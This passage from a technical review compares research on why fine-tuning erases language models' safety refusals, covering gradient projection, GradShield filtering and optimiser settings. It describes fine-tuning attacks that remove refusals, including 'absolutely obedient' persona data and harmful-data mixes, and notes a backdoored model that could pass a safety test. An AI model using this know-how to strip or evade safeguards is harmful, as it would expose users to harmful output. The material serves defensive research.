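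The table compares the original models with models trained on the same 500 examples, with and without the removal. Compliance is the percentage of dangerous-sounding but harmless prompts that the model answers, averaged over five test sets. Safety is the percentage of safe answers to 516 harmful prompts.

| Model | Original: compliance / safety | Ordinary training | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
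| Gemma-7B | 71.7 / 97.5 | 76.0 / 97.7 | 82.8 / 98.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.9 / 99.8 | 85.5 / 97.9 | 87.4 / 98.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.0 / 99.8 | 84.0 / 99.8 | 86.8 / 98.8 |

On the two Llama models, adding helpful answers to the data raised compliance by about 24 percentage points, and removing the conflicting directions added only two or three more. On Gemma, the removal contributed more than the data did. The paper also uses a finer measure, which compares the log-probability of a refusal with that of a helpful answer. By this measure, the removal accounts for 8% to 17% of the total improvement in each model, and the added data accounts for the rest.

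The removal made almost no difference to safety on Llama-2-7B, changing the score by one answer on each of two prompt sets. On a separate set of 100 harmful prompts, the model scored 95% with the removal and 96% with ordinary training on the same data. On the set of 516, it scored 98.06% with the removal and 97.87% with ordinary training.

A simpler remedy would be to give the harmful examples less weight. The paper rejects this because those examples teach the model to refuse, and weakening them could make it less safe. The argument is reasonable but, as in the dispute over tuned weighted sums, the key question is whether some weight gives the same compliance at the same level of safety.

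The researchers also checked whether gradients predict behaviour, which is the most informative part of the study for the wider question. For each harmless prompt, the inner products predict how much a step on the harmful examples will shift the model towards refusing. The researchers took such a step, without AdamW, and measured the actual shift. The rank correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.37 for Gemma, 0.24 for Llama-2-7B and 0.35 for Llama-2-13B. These correlations are positive but modest, even though a first-order prediction should work best for a single plain step.

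By the leakage measure described earlier, AdamW's rescaling mostly preserved the projection. Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the rescaled gradient's length lay in the refusal subspace, 84% to 89% less than without the projection. The measurement leaves out AdamW's averaging over recent steps and covers a subspace of only ten dimensions, so SPF's larger removal could leak more or less. Zhang and colleagues did reduce the averaging, however, giving the newest gradient half of the weight instead of the usual tenth.

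### Two meanings of a safety direction

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to recommend the opposite of SPF. SPF keeps each update perpendicular to a set of safety directions, whereas AsFT penalises updates perpendicular to a safety direction, on the grounds that they damage refusals fastest.

The two methods define the direction differently. SPF uses the gradient of a refusal loss, which shows how a small change to the current weights would affect refusals. AsFT subtracts a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. The result, which Yang and colleagues call the alignment direction, shows how far and in what direction safety training moved the weights.

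Both pieces of advice can be right, as a model with two weights shows. Let its safety loss be ½(0.01x² + y²), and suppose safety training moved it from (−10, 0), where the loss is 0.5, to the minimum at (0, 0). The alignment direction is then x. Moving one unit from the minimum along x raises the loss by only 0.005, while moving one unit along y raises it by 0.5, so the dangerous direction is perpendicular to the alignment direction. If training on user data then moves the weights to (1, 1), the safety gradient is (0.01, 1), which points almost entirely along y. SPF would remove movement along y, and AsFT would penalise it.

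Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move the weights of three models before safety broke down. They could move them 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning in Llama-2, 44 times as far in Qwen-2 and 67 times as far in Gemma-2. This fits the example, but it shows only that harmful fine-tuning is a dangerous direction. Being perpendicular to the alignment direction can't be what makes it dangerous, because almost every direction in a space this large is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and the earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on found that models tolerate moderate movement in random directions.

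Their cosines don't support the stronger claim either. The cosine between the alignment direction and harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and they conclude that harmful updates are unusually perpendicular to the alignment direction. But in a billion dimensions a typical random cosine is about 0.00003, so the harmful cosine is about 20 times larger than chance. A value of 0.0085 would be typical in only about 14,000 dimensions, so the random directions were probably not spread evenly over the weights.

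AsFT protects refusals without refusal data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 news-topic examples at harmful-data ratios from 0 to 0.2. The average harmful score was 4.1% with AsFT, 16.2% with SafeInstr and 21.5% without a defence, while accuracy was 83% to 84% in all three cases. On maths at a harmful-data ratio of 0.1, AsFT lowered the harmful score from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%.

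The reason could be simpler than the geometry suggests. If the alignment direction is a single direction, the penalty covers every dimension of the update except one. It is then almost the same as a penalty on the total distance from the aligned model, like the fixed proximal penalty that Huang and colleagues tested without refusals. (Yang and colleagues write their projection as a matrix formula. For a square weight difference of full rank, that formula would leave nothing to penalise, so they presumably intend something closer to the single direction.)

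Yang and colleagues tried to show that the choice of direction matters by penalising movement along the alignment direction instead, which did not reduce the harmful score at any strength. But a harmful update has a cosine of only 0.0006 with that direction, so the experiment compares penalising nearly all of the update with penalising almost none of it. Penalising the whole update at the same strength would show whether the alignment direction adds anything.

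A variant of AsFT for providers without access to an unaligned model is closer to SPF. It finds a harmful direction by training on harmful data, then steers fine-tuning towards updates perpendicular to that direction. With 10% harmful data and 500 to 2,500 examples, the harmful score averaged 9.0%, compared with 14.8% without a defence and 3.2% for standard AsFT. Accuracy was about 84% for all three. Avoiding a specific harmful direction therefore gave some protection, but less than penalising updates in nearly every direction.

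### Curvature and subspaces that stay fixed

GOAL and AsFT choose their directions once, before training, while SPF recomputes them at every conflicting step. Springer and colleagues predict that the user gradient will bend, which is a serious problem for a provider who checks the user data once and then trains normally. The bending matters less if a method removes the sensitive directions at every step, because exact removal stops the weights from moving along them.

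A fixed subspace has a different weakness, because the sensitive directions may change as the model moves. For example, if the safety loss is ½(y − x²)², a valley with a curved floor, and training starts at (0, 0), the sensitive direction there is y. A method that permanently removes movement along y still lets the user data push the model along x, and the safety loss rises as ½x⁴. Doubling the distance from x = 0.5 to x = 1 multiplies the loss by 16, from about 0.03 to 0.5.

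Recomputing the direction avoids most of this. At (0.1, 0) the safety gradient is (0.002, −0.01), which has a small component along x, so projecting the user gradient away from it makes the next step run parallel to the valley floor. The drift bound for SPF describes the remaining rise, which comes from the length of each step.

The over-refusal study provides some evidence about how quickly safety directions change in a language model. The researchers computed a refusal subspace before training, then tested it on checkpoints from five epochs of training. It held between 82% and 89% of the energy in the gradients of new harmful prompts, so it stayed useful over about 600 steps. However, the training data included refusals, which would tend to keep the safety gradient stable. Training on a customer's file with harmful examples might change the gradient faster.

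Another approach avoids the curvature problem for a limited set of prompts. Null-space methods, which researchers first developed to stop networks forgetting old tasks, restrict the inputs to which an update responds. If X contains the inputs that a layer receives on the refusal prompts, the method allows only weight changes ΔW that satisfy

ΔW X = 0

The layer's output on those prompts then stays the same, however large the change is. If every layer satisfies the condition, the whole model's output on those prompts also stays the same, and curvature has no effect. The guarantee covers only inputs that are combinations of the stored ones. Storing more prompts widens the protection but leaves fewer directions for learning the task, and once the stored inputs to a layer span all 4,096 of its dimensions, that layer can't change at all.

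## Experiments that change the data or the optimiser instead

Projection protects refusals by changing the direction of the user gradient. Other experiments instead change the training examples or how the optimiser uses the gradients. If conflict is the main cause of the damage, training on examples that conflict less with refusals should be much safer, and smaller optimiser steps should not help much when the model learns the same amount.

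### Low-conflict examples still damage refusals

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, some random and some chosen for low conflict by two published ranking methods. They also tested two versions of the model first trained on extra safety data. Before the Alpaca fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 6.2% for the original model and 0% for those two versions. The table gives the rates after fine-tuning, in per cent.

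| Starting model | Random examples | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

With the first ranking, low-conflict examples caused a 34%, 35% and 14% smaller rise than random examples in the three models. With the second, the rise was 14% and 26% smaller in the first two models, but the third did worse than with random examples. Guo and colleagues got 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6% when they ran the random condition elsewhere in the paper, so a difference of three or four points could easily be noise.

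Guo and colleagues write that these results rule out conflict as the primary cause, and elsewhere that conflict changes how severe the damage is. The second statement fits the table better. They also say that the examples with the most conflict do comparable damage, but give no figures for them.

The first ranking, mentioned earlier, scores examples by how similar their gradients are to the gradient of harmful examples, so it doesn't directly measure conflict with refusals. An example can be unlike harmful data and still conflict with refusals. In the earlier two-weight model, the harmful gradient was (−4, 3) and the safety gradient was (1, 0). An ordinary example with gradient (−1, −2) has an inner product of −2 with the harmful gradient, so it would rank as low-conflict. But its inner product with the safety gradient is −1, so training on it would still raise the safety loss.

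The ranking also describes the model before training, but conflict can develop as the weights change. Guo and colleagues trained on user data alone, so the updates contained no safety gradient for the user gradient to conflict with. Their experiment shows that user data can destroy refusals without resembling harmful data, but the user gradient may still have worked against refusals during training.

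Updating all the weights on 100 random instructions lowered the original Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Using 5,000 instructions lowered it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some of Llama's lost safety may therefore reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that refusals are especially fragile. In the version given extra safety training, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 72.4%, while the MMLU score fell by only three points.

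With LoRA, a small amount of the same kind of data did almost no harm. After fine-tuning on 100 instructions, the original Llama model had an attack success rate of 2.4%, lower than before fine-tuning, and an MMLU score of 68.2%. After 5,000 instructions, the attack success rate was 44.8%. Most of the defences described earlier use LoRA, so for a provider with a similar set-up, 100 harmless examples probably would not remove a model's refusals, though thousands might.

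### A late route from recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues propose an alternative explanation to gradient conflict, in which a model recognises harmful prompts in its earlier layers and turns this recognition into a refusal in its last few. They argue that fine-tuning on ordinary data leaves the recognition intact but disrupts the step that turns it into a refusal.

They looked for this route with a logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into next-token scores, as if that layer were the last. The refusal margin is the highest score among tokens that typically open a refusal, minus the highest score among tokens that open a compliant answer. In the aligned model, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 instructions, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier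 and ended higher.

The logit lens only observes the model, so they also intervened with activation patching. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompt, copied the internal state after one layer from one model (the donor) into the other (the base), and let the remaining layers run. They did this at the position where the answer begins, and measured

effect = (margin after patching − base margin) / (donor margin − base margin)

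An effect of 1 means the copied state transferred the whole difference between the models. Copying the aligned model's state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Copying in the other direction made the aligned model's margin negative.

The 96.9% is weak evidence of where in the model the damage occurred. After the last layer, a model only normalises the state and multiplies it by a matrix to get the token scores. If the two models shared those final parts, copying this state would restore exactly 100% of the margin, wherever the damage had occurred. The results for earlier layers are a better test. Guo and colleagues report that the effect grows with depth and becomes dominant at the last layer. Damage spread evenly over the layers would also make the effect grow with depth, so the case for a late route depends on how sharp the final jump is.

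Their other evidence is that refusals are easy to recover. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after an attack with 100 instructions, and 50 examples were enough after 5,000 instructions. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, also lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 safety examples.

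The result with the opening phrase is weak evidence that the model still recognises harm, because even models without safety training tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. A useful control would start the answers to harmless prompts with the same phrase. If the model refused those too, the phrase itself would be causing the refusals.

Quick recovery from ten examples suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the mechanism for refusing in place. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* supports a similar view, finding that the geometry of the loss on harmful content survives fine-tuning. Its method restores safety after fine-tuning by raising the loss on harmful inputs while trying to preserve task performance. But recovery would also be quick under the conflict explanation, because the safety gradient grows as the weights drift, so a few steps on refusals could push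 them back. Guo and colleagues tested the recovered models on general ability but not on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so some of the recovery could be exaggerated refusal.

The two explanations can both be true, because a late route is about where the damage occurs and conflict is about why a training step causes it. The user gradient could oppose refusals mainly in the last layers, where Bach and colleagues also found the largest cosines between ordinary instructions and the direction back to the unaligned model. Measuring the angle between the user and safety gradients in each layer, at several points in a run like that of Guo and colleagues, would test this.

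### Learning rate, batch size and weight averaging

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimiser settings cause much of the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 ordinary instructions, and on Alpaca. In separate runs they varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005, the batch size from 16 to 256, and the number of batches whose gradients they summed before each step. They trained for more epochs when a setting slowed learning.

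They compared the best settings with several methods from continual learning, the study of how networks learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage, then the score from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following. An answer counts as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase.

| Method | Uses refusal data | Dolly | Alpaca |
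|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 16.0 / 4.46 | 18.5 / 4.98 |
| Best settings | no | 4.6 / 4.89 | 8.1 / 4.67 |
| Distance penalty | no | 14.4 / 3.81 | 18.5 / 4.13 |
| Weight averaging | no | 2.7 / 4.33 | 3.1 / 5.38 |
| Refusals mixed in | yes | 4.8 / 4.30 | 9.8 / 4.97 |
| A-GEM | yes | 0.6 / 3.81 | 2.3 / 4.16 |

Better training settings preserved refusals about as well as mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data. They also cut the attack success rate from 45.8% to 0% on the "absolutely obedient agent" examples that Qi and colleagues had used against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

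Optimiser settings matter for the conflict explanation because they can be changed while the data stays the same. To first order, the damage from opposed gradients depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the rate and doubling the steps leaves this product unchanged but halves the damage from curvature. So if the model learns just as much with smaller steps and keeps more of its refusals, curvature or noise must cause some of the damage.

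It is less clear that the models learned as much. MT-Bench covers skills that Llama-2-7B-Chat already had, so a model that learned almost nothing could still score well, and the comparison leaves out the original model's score. With the obedience examples, a rate of 0% could mean the model never adopted the persona. A fairer comparison would match the runs by their loss on held-out Dolly examples.

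Models trained with the best settings were also more cautious. Kim and colleagues took three models trained on Dolly and tested them on harmless prompts from a collection of jailbreaks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the best settings lowered the score on these prompts from 80.5% to 74.8% for Llama, from 88.6% to 80.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 82.9% to 77.6% for Phi-3. Harmful prompts from the same collection still succeeded in 49–67% of cases, compared with 58–83% after ordinary fine-tuning.

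A-GEM, the method with the lowest attack success rates, projects the user gradient as SafeGrad does but doesn't add the safety gradient. It did much better than mixing in refusals, which is evidence that the direction of the user gradient matters even when the user data is harmless. However, its MT-Bench score was lower, and Llama's score on the harmless jailbreak-style prompts fell to 67.6%.

Kim and colleagues favour weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights:

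θ̄ₜ = β θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) θₜ

Averaging worked best with β = 0.25, but it is unclear why. The original model's share of the average after t steps is βᵗ, which is about one millionth after ten steps, and an epoch on Dolly lasts about 1,800 steps at their batch size of 8. Feeding the average back into training after each step would only shorten every step by a quarter. Perhaps their code mixes in the original weights each time, which would hold the model near its starting point. That would fit their finding that averaging only every ten steps left the attack success rate at 12.7%. It would also mean the model learned little from the user data.

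They explain their results by how far the weights move, since models that moved further tended to be less safe. But penalising distance barely helped in their comparison. They also added random noise to the weights, and refusals disappeared once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.004. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise of that size moves the weights a distance of about 330. Lu and colleagues trained a model to be harmful while moving its weights no more than 0.9. The models differ, but the first distance is several hundred times the second, which suggests that direction matters far more than distance.

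Kim and colleagues found that at a learning rate of 0.00005 the model diverges early in training and its attack success rate stays high. Guo and colleagues used the same rate when they updated all the weights in the low-conflict experiment. With these settings, ordinary data may do so much damage on its own that choosing examples with less conflict makes little difference.

Guo and colleagues got mixed results from ASAM, an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss, on the models with 256 extra safety examples. After 100 instructions, it lowered the attack success rate from 72.4% to 18.7% on Qwen but only from 85.7% to 77.6% on Llama. If long steps across a curved loss were the whole problem, one would expect a more consistent benefit.

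### Filtering user data by its gradients

A provider can also delete the examples that conflict most with refusals before training. *GradShield* does this with the harm estimate described earlier. Its safety score, for one harmful test prompt, is the model's raw score for starting the answer with "I", which usually begins a refusal, minus its raw score for "Sure":

S = z("I") − z("Sure")

The harm score of a training example x is then

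harm(x) = g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on that example and g is the optimiser's rescaling. Training moves the weights against g(∇L(x)), so a positive harm score means a step on the example makes "Sure" more likely relative to "I". Examples with large gradients can get high scores even when their steps align only weakly with the direction that favours "Sure".

The paper derives this score from a more natural measure that would take too much compute to calculate, the expected difference in safety between training with the example and training without it. The two are equal to first order when the learning rate is small, but the error grows with the number of training steps. The choice of test prompt matters little. Across 500 training examples, scores from one prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others.

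A provider doesn't know how many examples to delete, so GradShield searches for a threshold:

1. Fine-tune on the whole file and test the result. If the model is safe, release it.
2. If not, compute the harm score of every example on the original model.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, set the threshold at the top of the lower group. Otherwise, set it two standard deviations above the mean.
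4. Delete the examples above the threshold, fine-tune the original model on the rest and test again.
5. If the model is still unsafe, lower the threshold. If it performs the task too poorly, raise it. Reject the job after a fixed number of attempts.

The main test of this search used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and files of 1,000 examples, which mixed dialogue summaries with harmful prompts that had compliant answers. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. There was no second search at the two lowest ratios.

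| Harmful ratio | No defence | One search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 | – |
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | – |
| 0.5 | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 97 | 95 | 25 |

Word overlap with the reference summaries was between 0.50 and 0.54 in every run, compared with 0.34 before training. Even at a harmful ratio of 0.9, the remaining 100 summaries were enough for the model to learn the task. The filter worked less well at that ratio because most of the file was harmful, and a single threshold left too much harmful data in.

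Like the runs that varied the harmful ratio, these results can't separate the effect of gradient conflict from the effect of learning the harmful answers. The obedience examples are a better test because they contain nothing harmful. Adding 100 of them to 1,000 dialogue summaries gave an attack success rate of 75% without a defence, 53% after filtering with Llama Guard, 29% with OpenAI's moderation filter and 1% with GradShield. GradShield thus used the gradient on the original model to identify damaging examples that the content-based filters missed.

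That supports a link between conflict and harm, but obedience examples are very unlike dialogue summaries, so a method that deleted anything unusual might have found them too. Ranking the same examples by gradient length alone would be a useful comparison, because Bach and colleagues found that subsets with long and medium gradients differed greatly in harm but had nearly equal cosines. They therefore propose choosing training examples by their gradients.

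GradShield's filtering worked while training on low-conflict data failed to protect refusals, probably because the rest of the training data differed. Once GradShield had removed the harmful examples, LoRA training on the remaining dialogue summaries did little harm. The Alpaca instructions did a great deal of harm when Guo and colleagues updated every weight, and filtering cannot help if nearly every example contributes to the damage.

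The method takes more compute than the paper implies. Scoring the file takes about as long as one epoch, which the paper counts as 25% extra on a four-epoch job. But a contaminated file also needs a second fine-tuning run, which brings the total to as many as nine epochs instead of four. A harmless file that passes the first test needs almost no extra compute.

The search relies on a trustworthy safety test and assumes there are no backdoors, so a provider could release a model with a hidden trigger, like the one Qi and colleagues trained, without filtering anything.

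### Similarity between refusals and user data

How well a model's refusals survive fine-tuning may also depend on which refusals it learned beforehand. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by building their own aligned models. They started from Llama-2-7B without safety training, taught it to follow instructions on 52,000 conversations, and added safe answers to harmful prompts from BeaverTails. They selected these safety examples to be the most similar to the later user data, the least similar, or random. They measured similarity as the cosine between the model's internal states at the end of each example, so it is a property of the text rather than the gradients.

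With 5,000 safe answers, the three kinds of model all had a harmful score of about 7% before fine-tuning. The table gives harmful scores after fine-tuning, in per cent. For SafeInstr, the added refusals came to 3% for the two harmless datasets and 10% for the harmful one.

| User data | Defence | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | none | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Alpaca | SafeInstr | 27.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 |
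| Dialogue summaries | none | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Dialogue summaries | SafeInstr | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | none | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | SafeInstr | 46.7 | 45.0 | 40.7 |

Models aligned on dissimilar data usually kept more of their refusals, but the differences are small. The percentages suggest a test set of about 300 prompts, so a score near 40% has a standard error of almost three points. When fine-tuned on harmful data without a defence, the model aligned on dissimilar data did worst. With 1,000 safe answers and Alpaca as the user data, the random selection did worst, at 56.3% compared with 48.3% and 45.3%.

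Differences were larger on Llama-2-13B, where the harmful score after training on dialogue summaries was 80.3% with similar data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. But part of that gap existed before any fine-tuning, since Hsiung and colleagues report average starting scores of 16.7% and 10.3%, respectively.

Mixing in refusals had a far larger effect than similarity. On dialogue summaries, it lowered the 7B model's harmful score by more than 30 points, whichever alignment data the model had started with. This agrees with the joint training runs by Ham and colleagues, in which the benefit of including refusals far outweighed any harm from conflict.

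Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model aligned on a narrow range of data overfits to it, and that fine-tuning on similar user data then overwrites what the model learned. This resembles the conflict explanation, since similar inputs use many of the same weights. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also includes data similarity and the overlap between contexts in its mathematical analysis of the trade-off. But the sign of the inner product of the two gradients depends on whether the answers are compatible as well as on how similar the inputs are.

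Kim and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Fine-tuning on 15,000 instructions from the ORCA dataset left Llama-2-7B-Chat with an attack success rate of 0%, and ORCA was more similar to a set of refusals than Dolly or Alpaca were. They used a different measure of similarity, on which all three datasets scored 0.013 or less out of 1. They doubt that this similarity explains the result. Neither group measured the angle between the user and safety gradients on these datasets. If ORCA's gradients oppose refusals as much as Dolly's do, gradient conflict could not explain why only Dolly damaged the model.
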